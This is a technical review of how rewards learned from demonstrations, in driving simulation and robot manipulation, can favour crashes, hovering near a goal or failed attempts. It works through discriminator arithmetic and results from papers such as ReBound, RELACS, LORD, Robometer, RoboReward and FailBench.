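Konstantinidis and colleagues wrote that their constant promotes survival without changing the optimal behavior with respect to the discriminator. But their episodes differ in length. In the example, adding 5 at each step raises the return by 92.3 over 50 steps and by only 9.75 over two, which changes driving on from the worse choice to the better one.

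The theory of reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. Adding 5 to every step is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −100 in every state, since 0.95 × (−100) + 100 = 5. But the theorem that guarantees shaping won't change the best policy requires a potential of zero where the episode ends, so the last step would have to receive 100 instead of 5. Crashing would then return 98.05 and driving on 81.5, so a version of the constant that preserved the best policy would not have stopped the cars from driving off the track.

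The constant doesn't change which driving the discriminator rates as realistic, but the policy maximises the total reward, and it can increase that total by taking longer. Suppose one car drives realistically and finishes its route in 20 steps, scoring 0 at each. Another drives slowly for all 50 steps, scoring −1 at each. Without the constant, their returns are 0 and −18.5. With it, they are 64.2 and 73.8, so the slow car has the higher return. As the policy slowed down, the discriminator would get better at recognising slow driving and lower its score, so training might settle somewhere in between, at a point that would depend on the size of the constant.

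### An offset that follows the discriminator

Adding a fixed constant can also stop working when the discriminator improves. If a better discriminator gives the learner's steps a D of 0.005 instead of 0.27, the AIRL reward is −5.3, and adding 5 only raises it to −0.3. The reward is still negative, so crashing early again gives the higher return.

Later in 2025, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, replaced the constant with an offset that they recalculate in every round of training:

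offset = target average reward − current average reward before the offset.

If the discriminator's scores average −4.6 over the steps in one round and the target is 9, the offset added to each score is 13.6. If the discriminator improves and the average falls to −6, the offset rises to 15. The average reward therefore stays at the target, and the differences between steps still come from the discriminator.

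They tried every odd-numbered target from 1 to 39 on two datasets, training five models with different random seeds for each target. INTERACTION is the dataset from their earlier study, and DeepScenario is a commercial one with many more pedestrians and cyclists. Higher targets generally led to fewer collisions and fewer cars leaving the road, with most of the improvement at the low end of the range. As the target increased, the distance between simulated and recorded positions after ten seconds also fell at first, but then rose. On DeepScenario, the turning point was a target of 9. They interpret the rise as a sign that higher targets were making the model more robust but less realistic.

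This pattern would be unexpected if the size of the offset made no difference to the best behaviour. The sweep is consistent with the arithmetic, but it can't prove this by itself, because a trained policy is never perfectly optimal and the offset could also affect how well the policy learns.

The final tests used targets of 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION. To find out what the adaptive offset contributed, the researchers trained their older driving model, GraphAIRL, both with it and with the constant of 5. The table gives averages over seven seeds, and its collision rates exclude pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

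| Test | Collisions, constant of 5 | Collisions, adaptive offset | Position error, constant of 5 | Position error, adaptive offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScenario | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

Collisions fell in all three tests. On INTERACTION, they roughly halved, but the cars ended up about half a metre further from the recorded cars' positions. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.48 and 0.25 percentage points for the collision rates and 0.35 and 0.47 metres for the position errors, so the fall in collisions is more certain than the rise in position error. The overall score that Konstantinidis and colleagues used to select models, which combines position error with failures, got slightly worse, from 12.49 to 12.94. On DeepScenario,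 the difference in position error was smaller than the variation between seeds.

Their new driving model had a collision rate of 0.38% on both datasets. They trained it only with the adaptive offset, so the GraphAIRL comparison is better evidence of the offset's effect.

With a target of 33, almost every step before a crash must have a positive reward. The AIRL formula gives 4.6 for a step that the discriminator is 99% sure is human and −4.6 for one that it is 99% sure is simulated, a difference of about 9. A step that scored 9 below the average would still receive 24. Yet this setting gave fewer collisions than the constant of 5, because collisions depend on how much reward a car loses by crashing.

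### When the car can drive on after a crash

Another way to remove the incentive is to keep the episode going. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a simulator in which a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is but remains in the scene. Its reward is hand-written, but the same rule could help with a learned one. If the wrecked car still scored −1 a step, crashing would return −18.5, the same as driving on. But the discriminator might score a stationary wreck well, because recorded traffic contains plenty of stationary cars.

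*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lets cars drive on after a collision. Its hand-written reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25 before discounting. If the collision had ended the episode, the car would have received the same penalty but lost its chance to reach the goal, leaving it with −0.75.

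Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this extra loss a hidden collision penalty and measured its effects. They trained one-tenth-scale racing cars with a hand-written reward for speed, minus a penalty proportional to the speed just before an impact. After a collision, a separate controller reversed the car away from the wall, and the learned policy then took over again. In reality, therefore, a collision cost a few seconds, but standard training software treats it as the end of the task. The difference is

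hidden penalty = γ^(steps to the collision + steps to recover) × value after recovery.

In one of their simulations, the value of driving well away from a collision was about 26, recovery took 38 steps on average, and γ was 0.99. If the value after recovery was also about 26, the hidden penalty just before an impact was about 18. The penalty written into the reward was at most 3 at that track's speed limit. A faster recovery makes the hidden penalty larger, because ending the episode then discards driving the car could have resumed sooner.

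The value after recovery was positive here because the reward was mostly for speed. If this value had been negative, as it was for the cars that left the track, the same formula would have given a hidden bonus for crashing.

Honda and colleagues compared several ways of handling collisions. Besides ending the task, the software could treat recovery as instantaneous, or it could discount the value after recovery by the time the car actually lost, as their own method does. Their method also uses reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward to make learning more stable. They tested the trained policies on three simulated tracks, with 50 runs on each, and counted how many ended in a collision:

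| Treatment of collisions in training | LabTrack-Sim | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends the task | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Ends the task, with centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Instant recovery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actual recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Actual recovery time, with centring (ReBound) | 3% | 30% | 33% |

When the car recovered instantly, a collision reduced the return only by the penalty written into the reward, and the policies drove so aggressively that every run ended in a collision. Ending the task at a collision reduced the return much more, but most runs still ended in one. Honda and colleagues found that the network estimating future returns had smoothed over the sudden drop just before an impact, where accurate estimates matter most in racing. Their own way of handling collisions produces a smaller drop, which the network could fit more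 closely.

Counting the recovery time didn't account for the whole improvement. On two of the three tracks, counting it without centring led to more collisions than ending the task at a crash. Centring while still ending the task reduced collisions on all three, but the resulting policy on LabTrack-Sim averaged only 0.59 metres per second. With a different learning algorithm, ReBound improved the average return on two tracks and lowered it on the third.

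They also trained a physical car once with each of two methods. The ReBound car averaged 2.00 metres per second when it could recover from collisions and continue, while the car whose training treated collisions as the end of the episode averaged 1.36.

The method assumes that the car can always recover, which is reasonable for a toy car on a track lined with soft hoses. On a public road, a serious collision may end the journey, and software that assumed a quick recovery would count the collision as far less bad than it is unless the written penalty made up the difference.

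## Why the moments before a crash can look like good driving

Handling the end of an episode correctly changes how much reward a car loses by crashing, but not the rewards for the steps before the crash, which still come from the discriminator. Those rewards measure how closely each step resembles the demonstrations, and a step can resemble good driving even if a collision follows it.

### A ratio of visit frequencies

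Suppose the recorded drivers spend a share p_E of their steps following another car closely at a steady speed, and the policy spends a share p_π of its steps doing the same. (For exact positions and speeds, these shares become densities.) If training uses equal numbers of recorded and simulated steps, this situation adds the following amount to the discriminator's loss:

−p_E ln D − p_π ln(1 − D).

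Raising D lowers the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where the two effects balance, at p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), so the ideal output is

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

Putting this into the AIRL formula leaves only the ratio of the two densities:

ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln(p_E / p_π).

If the experts' density is 0.02 and the policy's is 0.01, D is 2/3 and the reward is ln 2, or about +0.69. GAIL's formula gives 1.10.

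Neither density depends on what happens next. Suppose every recorded driver slows down a second later, while the policy holds its speed and hits the car ahead every time. The step still earns +0.69, the same as if the policy never crashed. What happens next affects only the rewards for later steps. Experts hardly ever come within three metres of another car at speed, so steps that close should earn low rewards. Comparing the returns would show whether these low rewards outweigh the earlier ones.

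Because the reward depends on this ratio, it changes as the policy does. If the policy starts following closely in 4% of its steps, the reward for doing so falls to −0.69. Once the policy matches the experts everywhere, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for every step that either of them takes. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this point about GAIL. If training succeeded perfectly, the discriminator could not be used to tell safe moments from dangerous ones.

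With an ideal discriminator and crash-free recordings, the AIRL reward is minus infinity once a crash is unavoidable. Any recorded driver in that state would have gone on to crash, so the recordings can't contain it and the experts' density there is zero. A high reward before a crash therefore means that either the driver could still have avoided the crash or the discriminator isn't ideal. Its inputs may omit something important, it may have no data near the crash, or it may rely on an irrelevant cue. Even an ideal discriminator will reward avoidable danger if the demonstrators take risks themselves.

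### Inputs that omit the closing speed

Suppose the densities of 0.02 and 0.01 describe all driving at a gap of 15 metres, and the discriminator receives the gap but not the closing speed. At that gap, the recorded drivers nearly always match the speed of the car ahead. The policy spends half its time at that gap closing at 10 metres per second, which puts it 1.5 seconds from impact.

| At a gap of 15 metres | Expert density | Policy density | Ideal AIRL reward |
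| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds matched | 0.0199 | 0.005 | +1.38 |
| Closing at 10 metres per second | 0.0001 | 0.005 | −3.91 |
| Closing speed unknown | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.69 |

The discriminator gives both situations a reward of +0.69 because closing speed isn't among its inputs. If it were, the discriminator would penalise the dangerous approach heavily. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the inputs for the two situations would still be identical.

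Rewards built from hand-chosen features can have the same problem. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) examined a model of human drivers with four features: keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The weights came from demonstrations. The collision feature depended only on the distance between the centres of the vehicles, so it had the same value whether a car was waiting 10 metres behind another or approaching it at 20 metres per second from that distance. A larger weight would still penalise both equally. The feature also covered so little space to the side that, with lanes 4 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, a car had to cross the lane marking before the feature began to affect its reward.

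KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that a single camera frame carries no motion information, so the openly released driving policy it describes also receives the image from one second earlier. A reward model that scored single frames would have no direct way to tell a queue of stationary traffic from the same queue a moment before a collision.

Konstantinidis and colleagues gave their discriminator each vehicle's position, heading and velocity, but not its acceleration. When the car ahead starts to brake hard, its velocity barely changes at first, so the input briefly looks almost the same as in steady traffic.

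### Demonstrators who tailgate

Real drivers often leave too little room. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found drivers in rush-hour traffic prefer a minimum headway of about one second, measured from the front of one car to the front of the next. At 30 metres per second, behind a 5-metre car, this leaves 25 metres of clear road. If the car in front brakes hard, and the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, they need 30 metres to avoid a collision.

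When a driver follows one second behind another car, the car in front usually doesn't brake hard, and the recording shows an uneventful journey. An ideal discriminator rewards this one-second headway because drivers keep it. Crash-free recordings leave out the times when it led to a crash, so they make the habit look safer than it is.

A minority of drivers can make the learned reward favour tailgating. If one driver in ten tailgates for a fifth of the time and the others never do, the density of tailgating in the combined recordings is 0.02. A policy that tailgates in 1% of its steps then earns +0.69 for each of those steps. If it tailgates in only 0.01% of its steps, the reward for each rises to ln(0.02/0.0001), or 5.3. A policy that became safer than the demonstrators would therefore have a growing incentive to tailgate again.

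*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) describes a similar problem with IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator. When a mostly safe dataset includes a minority of adversarial drivers, the recovered reward partly reflects their intent, and collision rates rise above those of a safe expert. Koev's experiments used synthetic drivers, so the size of the effect in recordings of real traffic is uncertain.

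*InfoGAIL* (2017) had already noted that if the expert performs suboptimally, so will any policy trained on the recovered reward. Adding a separate reward for the task doesn't necessarily solve this. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) studied cars that have to avoid a collision while their rear wheels are sliding. When the demonstrated action is worse than the best available one, the task reward makes the policy less likely to choose it, but the imitation reward makes it more likely. For example, if the task reward is 0.5 higher for braking early and the imitation reward is 0.69 higher for braking late, the combined reward favours braking late.

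Designers sometimes want a reward that favours risky driving. Konstantinidis and colleagues built their model to predict how other people will drive, and they point out that such a model must reproduce tailgating and reckless driving, while the automated vehicle should drive conservatively. A reward that simulates traffic accurately could therefore be dangerous if used to control a car.

### States without data

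The ratio is undefined in states that neither the experts nor the policy visit, because both densities are zero there. Any value of D in those states gives the same training loss, so the reward there depends on how the network extrapolates from the states it has data for.

Suppose gaps on a fast road cluster around 30 metres in the recordings and around 50 metres for a policy that is still too cautious, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The log of the ratio between these two curves is a straight line:

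reward = (40 − gap) / 5.

The reward is −2 at 50 metres and +2 at 30 metres, which correctly encourages the policy to get closer. But a network that has learned this line has no data showing that the reward should stop rising at shorter distances. If it extends the line, the reward rises to +6 at 10 metres and peaks at +8 on contact.

In adversarial training, this error may correct itself. As the reward draws the policy closer to the car ahead, the policy starts crashing. The discriminator then trains on those crashes with the label 0, which lowers the reward at short gaps if the discriminator can recognise them from its inputs. If the policy never reaches those gaps during training, the error remains.

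*Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (2023) notes that GAIL's discriminator may be inaccurate in collisions because the demonstrations contain none, and that this hinders learning. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) reports a comparable failure in a model that predicts how other drivers will respond when a car merges. This model predicts behaviour rather than reward, but it too was trained only on collision-free driving. It predicted badly in near-collisions, so a manoeuvre could seem reasonable during planning but be catastrophic when the car carried it out.

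Extrapolation doesn't always produce a reward that favours crashes, even when the demonstrations contain none. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) inferred a reward for a simulated car with distance sensors pointing in several directions. The reward varied with the sensor readings much as one would expect, and after a few rounds of learning the car drove without collisions. This was an early result in a simple simulation.

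### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator can separate recorded from simulated driving using any difference between them, even one unrelated to driving well, such as the random variation that a policy adds to its actions while exploring. Suppose the discriminator has learned to associate smooth control with human drivers and jittery control with the policy. It would then give a high score to a car rolling smoothly towards a stopped lorry and a low score to one that braked jerkily but early enough to avoid the lorry. Konstantinidis and colleagues tried to remove this cue by adding noise to the recorded actions.

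When preparing the recordings, the researchers set the acceleration and steering angle of every stationary vehicle to exactly zero. This left a peak at zero in the recorded accelerations that the simulated cars didn't reproduce, so a discriminator might also learn that zero acceleration is a sign of a recorded car. If it applied this rule to moving cars too, it would rate holding a constant speed towards an obstacle as more human than braking. There's no evidence that this happened in their experiments, and the added noise would have made the pattern harder to detect.

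Speed can be a misleading cue. In most recorded driving, a car's speed changes little from one moment to the next. KE:SAI explains that a policy can reduce its training error by keeping its speed constant, but then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat or inertia problem. The research concerns policies trained to imitate drivers directly, but a discriminator trained on the same recordings could learn a similar shortcut and give high scores to any action that keeps the speed steady.

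Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* that a discriminator may exploit inappropriate features because it ignores the causes of the expert's behaviour. They trained policies to control a car's speed through a roundabout and tested them on 128 new scenarios of 15 seconds each. One policy used GAIL, and another used reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward that penalised collisions and encouraged forward movement. The discriminator's inputs included the speeds of the five nearest vehicles and the car's own positions over the previous two seconds, so missing speed information can't explain the results.

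| Measure | GAIL | Hand-written reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the recorded path over 5 seconds | 2.94 m | 3.74 m |
| Average distance from the recorded path over 15 seconds | 4.66 m | 8.13 m |
| Episodes with a collision | 40% | 17% |
| Episodes with a frontal collision | 30% | 10% |

The GAIL policy drove more like the recorded humans than the policy trained on a hand-written reward did, but it crashed more than twice as often. Some rear collisions were unavoidable because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. When Koeberle and colleagues let the other cars react, collision rates rose to 78% for GAIL and 40% for the hand-written reward, but frontal collision rates were much closer, at 27% and 24%.

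These results fit their explanation but don't test it directly. Unlike GAIL's reward, the hand-written reward explicitly penalised collisions, and that alone could account for much of the difference. The experiment also measured how the policies drove, but not the rewards they received just before they crashed.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how a reward trained only on demonstrations changes in the seconds before a crash. One obstacle, as Knox and colleagues point out, is the lack of any apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true value of different outcomes, which no one knows for driving. A researcher could still plot the reward before a crash and compare it with the reward for braking.

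The closest study is by Liu and colleagues, who used AIRL on drone recordings of a German motorway. They compared 1,024 events in which another car was tailgating the driver with 465 in which the car behind was at least three seconds away. The learned reward depended on the gap to the car ahead, both cars' speeds and the closing speed. In the tailgated events, positive rewards occurred mostly when the driver was closing on the car ahead.

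Liu and colleagues studied recordings of ordinary traffic, in which drivers routinely close a gap a little and then ease off. A positive reward for closing is therefore not an error in itself, though it looks like a preference for the moments before a crash. They also concluded that tailgated drivers kept closer to the car ahead while driving more cautiously in other respects. Their results show that a learned reward can favour closing on another car, but not whether it would still do so when a collision was imminent.

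### Predictable video and safe driving

Some newer reward models work directly from video. One approach trains a model to predict the next frames of a video and uses the probability it assigns to the actual frames as the reward. If the model has learned from videos of experts, frames that resemble expert driving should be more probable.

Probability also depends on how easy the scene is to predict. When a car approaches a stationary lorry on an empty road, each frame looks much like the last, with the lorry slightly larger. Pedestrians and cars at a busy junction can move in many ways, so even a good model may assign a low probability to what happens as a careful driver crosses it. The reward can therefore be higher for a crash than for skilful driving in a complicated scene.

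Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, in *RELACS*, tested this by comparing their own reward model with two earlier ones that they describe as likelihood-based: VIPER, from 2023, and Vista, a driving video model from 2024. They show three example clips, of expert driving, a crash and a scene with high uncertainty. The scores are:

| Example clip | Vista | VIPER | RELACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably expert driving | 0.87 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
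| Probably the crash | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Probably the uncertain scene | 0.77 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The pairing of scores with clips is an inference. RELACS gave only one of the three clips a low score, so that clip is probably the crash. The uncertain scene should be the clip with the lowest likelihood. If the pairing is right, Vista and VIPER both scored the crash above the uncertain scene, while RELACS gave the uncertain scene the maximum score.

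The RELACS model learned from COCA (Counterfactual CARLA), a dataset made with the CARLA driving simulator. COCA combines expert driving with alternatives labelled "go left", "go straight", "go right" and "no brake", so the model trains on the consequences of bad choices as well as good ones. Real recordings can't supply these comparisons because, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains, a real journey has only one outcome. That project used CARLA to rerun the same scene with a different action by the main car while everything else replayed identically. *CREStE* (2025), which learns rewards for robots moving through cities, asks people to supply the counterfactuals instead.

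RELACS compresses a short video segment into a sequence of tokens and passes them to a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. The model's outputs include a penalty for infractions, the value of the current state and the distance covered. It can also classify the infraction, such as hitting a vehicle, hitting a fixed object or leaving the road. The training therefore includes information about failures that ordinary demonstrations lack.

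Çakar and colleagues then scored driving videos from YouTube. The averages were:

| Model | Expert videos | Near-crash videos | Crash videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The three models use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Vista gave crashes and expert driving nearly the same score, and VIPER scored crashes slightly higher. The correlation between score and driving quality was 0.15 for Vista, −0.25 for VIPER and 0.66 for RELACS.

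RELACS separated the groups much better, but it still gave near crashes an average score of 0.82, only 0.10 below expert driving. A high score is partly reasonable, since the drivers in those clips avoided the collision. But RELACS also overrated the worst driving in the COCA test set, where each clip had a known score. It gave an average of 0.37 to clips that should have scored between 0 and 0.2, and 0.45 to those that should have scored between 0.2 and 0.4.

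All these figures are averages over whole clips. A crash clip can include the impact, so a low score for the impact may pull down the average even if the second before it scored high. The comparison shows that video likelihood is a poor measure of driving quality, but not how any of the three rewards changes as a car approaches a collision.

### High rewards in collision states

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, plotted rewards for individual states, including collisions. Their own rewards came from large pretrained models, not from driving demonstrations. At each step, one of these models converts a description of the current situation into a list of numbers and does the same for a phrase such as "a collision is happening". The reward is

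reward = 1 − similarity between the two lists.

The more closely the situation matches the description of a collision, the lower the reward. Ye and colleagues tried this with still images, with videos of the latest 30 frames, and with text. The text version calculated the time to collision from the distance and speed difference, then produced a sentence such as "A collision will be happening in 2 seconds" whenever that time fell below a threshold.

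The LORD experiments used GRAD, an earlier reinforcement learning method for the same highway simulator, as a comparison. GRAD's hand-written reward gave 0.2 for each step the car survived, plus a speed bonus that rose from 0 at the bottom of a set speed range to 0.8 at the top. A car halfway up the range earned 0.6 a step, whether the road ahead was empty or blocked.

The plots arranged states by distance to the car in front and difference in speed, with collisions marked. LORD consistently gave lower rewards when the car hit a slower one ahead. GRAD gave high rewards even in collision states, and its reward rose as the car went faster than the one in front. This is the clearest published example of a driving reward that favours a dangerous approach, but the effect comes from a speed bonus that a person wrote, not from an error in learning from demonstrations.

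A reward learned from demonstrations could behave in much the same way if speed dominated its score, for example because most of the recordings showed fast, free-flowing traffic. In GRAD, however, a reader can find the cause in the formula.

Ye and colleagues also tested the opposite use of the pretrained models, rewarding similarity to a phrase such as "Ego is driving safely" ("ego" is the car under control). In the densest traffic, this cut the share of successful runs from 59% to 24% with text, from 65% to 29% with images, and from 82% to 59% with video. They argue that safe driving can take endless forms, so it is hard for a model to match to a description, while a collision is much more concrete. They also suggest that policies trained on the safe-driving phrase learned to accelerate but did too little to avoid collisions.

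*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) later tested a related reward, based on models that combine vision and language, after removing the explicit collision penalty. Its policy had the lowest rate of what the researchers call extreme collisions, although two competing methods matched or exceeded it on navigation. Such a reward can therefore discourage some dangerous behaviour without a separate collision penalty.

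The gap in crashes between GRAD's policy and LORD's was smaller than the plots in *LORD* would suggest. In the traffic setting used for training, GRAD avoided a collision in 16 of 17 runs, and all three versions of LORD avoided one in all 17. In the densest traffic, GRAD and LORD with text each succeeded in 10 of 17 runs, LORD with images in 11, and LORD with video in 14. GRAD's high reward at the moment of a collision didn't make crashing worthwhile in most runs, probably because a car that crashed lost the rewards it would have earned by driving on.

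## Robot reward models that score failed attempts as successes

When a robot arm knocks over a cup, someone can stand the cup up and start again, so researchers can film hundreds of failures and check how a learned reward scores them. This is much harder to do with car crashes. Many of the rewards they have tested come from progress reward models, which are networks that estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed.

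### Labelling frames by progress

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on videos of successful demonstrations, each paired with an instruction such as "close the door". Frame t of a video with T frames gets the label t/T, so the 30th frame of 100 gets 0.3 and the last gets 1. The model takes the instruction and all the frames so far, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the label. *ReWiND* also pairs some videos with the wrong instruction and labels all their frames 0. When the robot tries a new task, the model's output for the latest frame becomes the reward for that step.

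Each frame's label records only how far through a successful video it occurred. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In the demonstrations, the gripper is just above the cup 40% of the way through and closes around it at 50%. A policy brings its gripper to the same place slightly too fast and is about to knock the cup over. The frame before contact looks like demonstration frames labelled around 0.4, so it scores about 0.4, not far below the 0.5 for a successful grasp.

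That score is reasonable for an expert, who would go on to pick up the cup, but too high for this policy. Once the cup is lying on its side, the network has to extrapolate, because no demonstration contains a fallen cup. If the network relies mainly on the arm's position, the score can keep rising as the empty gripper moves towards the shelf. *RARM* (2026) describes the general problem as high rewards for states that look plausible but are physically wrong.

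### Hovering near the goal

Even an accurate estimate of progress can be a bad reward. ReWiND pays the predicted progress at every step, adds a bonus for success and then ends the episode. Suppose the robot is holding the cup just above the shelf, at a progress of 0.9, with 50 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99. Putting the cup down takes one step and earns 1 plus the bonus. Holding it in the air earns 0.9 at every step, for a return of

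0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 35.5.

Hovering therefore has the higher return unless the bonus is above about 34.5. This is another case of survival bias, in which the robot avoids success because success ends the episode.

An obvious remedy is to pay only for increases in progress. Hovering then earns nothing and putting the cup down earns 0.1. But *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that this also changes the objective if there is discounting. With Φ for progress, the return over T steps works out as

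γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The part in square brackets rewards the robot for every step it spends at high progress. Suppose the robot has a poor grip on the cup. To finish, it must back off from a progress of 0.9 to 0.5, so it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.5 five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return is about −0.01, slightly worse than the return of 0 from hovering.

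Potential-based shaping avoids this, but it needs a separate reward for success, because shaping alone makes every policy equally good. *DenseReward* (2026) adds learned progress to the simulator's success signal. In simulated manipulation tasks, the combination did about as well as the success signal alone, or better.

### Rewards that rise during a failure

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) plotted the rewards from three models frame by frame during real failures. The first was a version of ReWiND that they trained on a large public collection of demonstrations. The second was Dopamine, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and usually produces text) that its developers had tuned to predict progress. The third was Generative Value Learning (GVL), from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024). GVL asks a general-purpose model how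 complete the task is in each frame of a video, and shuffles the frames so that the model can't simply score later ones higher.

In one clip, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

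These plots come close to the measurement missing for driving, but they cover only two example clips. They also don't compare the clumsy attempt's return with a careful one's, which would be needed to show an error.

Tian and colleagues made this kind of comparison using data from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for real robots and score the results. They added up each model's rewards over an attempt and checked whether the totals ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores. For picking up and placing objects, the three models' rankings matched the human ones on 72% to 77% of pairs. For using tools, they matched on only 52% to 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

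Researchers often evaluate progress models with value-order correlation, which can't detect this problem. The measure, which the GVL paper introduced, compares predicted progress with the order of the frames in expert videos, so a model that ignored the images and tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure reveals little about failures. The researchers trained three versions of a reward model and tested them on 976 new videos from three institutions, which showed human hands and five kinds of robot. The first version learned only from progress labels. The second also learned to choose the better of two videos, and the third did the same with comparisons that included failed attempts.

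| Training | Correlation with frame order in successful videos | Correlation with true ranking of attempts | Final reward, success minus failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions followed successful videos almost equally well, but the version with only progress labels barely separated successes from failures. Zhang and colleagues found that these two abilities conflicted directly. When they gave their network the position of every frame in the sequence, its correlation with the order of frames in unfamiliar demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its correlation with the true ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

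*ARS* (2026) proposes measuring, in videos that don't match the instruction, the share of time in which predicted progress is not rising. This catches models whose predictions simply rise with elapsed time. However, a model that always output zero would get a perfect score, so the measure has to be read alongside the share of time in which predicted progress rises in correctly labelled expert videos.

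### Making failures out of successful videos

Public robot datasets contain few failures, so researchers create artificial ones. ReWiND plays part of a successful video backwards. If the video runs forwards until the gripper has grasped a cup and then reverses, it looks as though the robot has dropped the cup and moved away. The progress labels decrease during the reversed part, which teaches the network that progress can fall.

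Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks, with two failures, two near successes and two successes for each. Without rewinding, the correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.56. But a reversed video can only show positions that occurred in the original, so it can't show a cup rolling off the table or a lid hitting a bowl that the demonstrator avoided. Tian and colleagues similarly object that altered successes don't represent the failures a robot's own actions cause.

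In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) keep a video's images but change its instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Each example gets a score from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. They used 45,072 examples to train two vision-language models, including the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward-8B.

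The RoboReward benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every score. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, had an error of 0.91. These averages treat a score that is too high the same as one that is too low, so they don't show how often a model scored a failure as a success.

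The benefit of the manufactured failures depended on the test. The table gives the average errors of a smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena episodes only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that training on manufactured failures is necessary for a reward model to work across many robots and scenes. But it made almost no difference on the RoboArena episodes, where the failures happened naturally. Most of the other failures in the benchmark were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data, so the model may have learned partly to recognise how the researchers made them.

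### How often failures pass as successes

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) raise this concern about benchmarks in general in *FailBench*. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Of these, 1,176 were failures, about three-quarters of which had happened naturally. They tested whether thirteen models could tell if each attempt had succeeded, and scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

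The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and RoboReward-8B scored 0.62. Models tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the pretrained models they started from. The models did well when they could see which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. A fully inserted peg looks much like one that has stopped a few millimetres short.

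Models with the same balanced accuracy of 0.62 can have different false-positive rates, the share of failures they label as successes. A model that correctly labelled 90% of successes would mislabel 66% of failures, while one that correctly labelled 34% of successes would mislabel 10% of failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards success in the models' written reasoning when the evidence was unclear, although two of the specialised models nearly always answered "failure".

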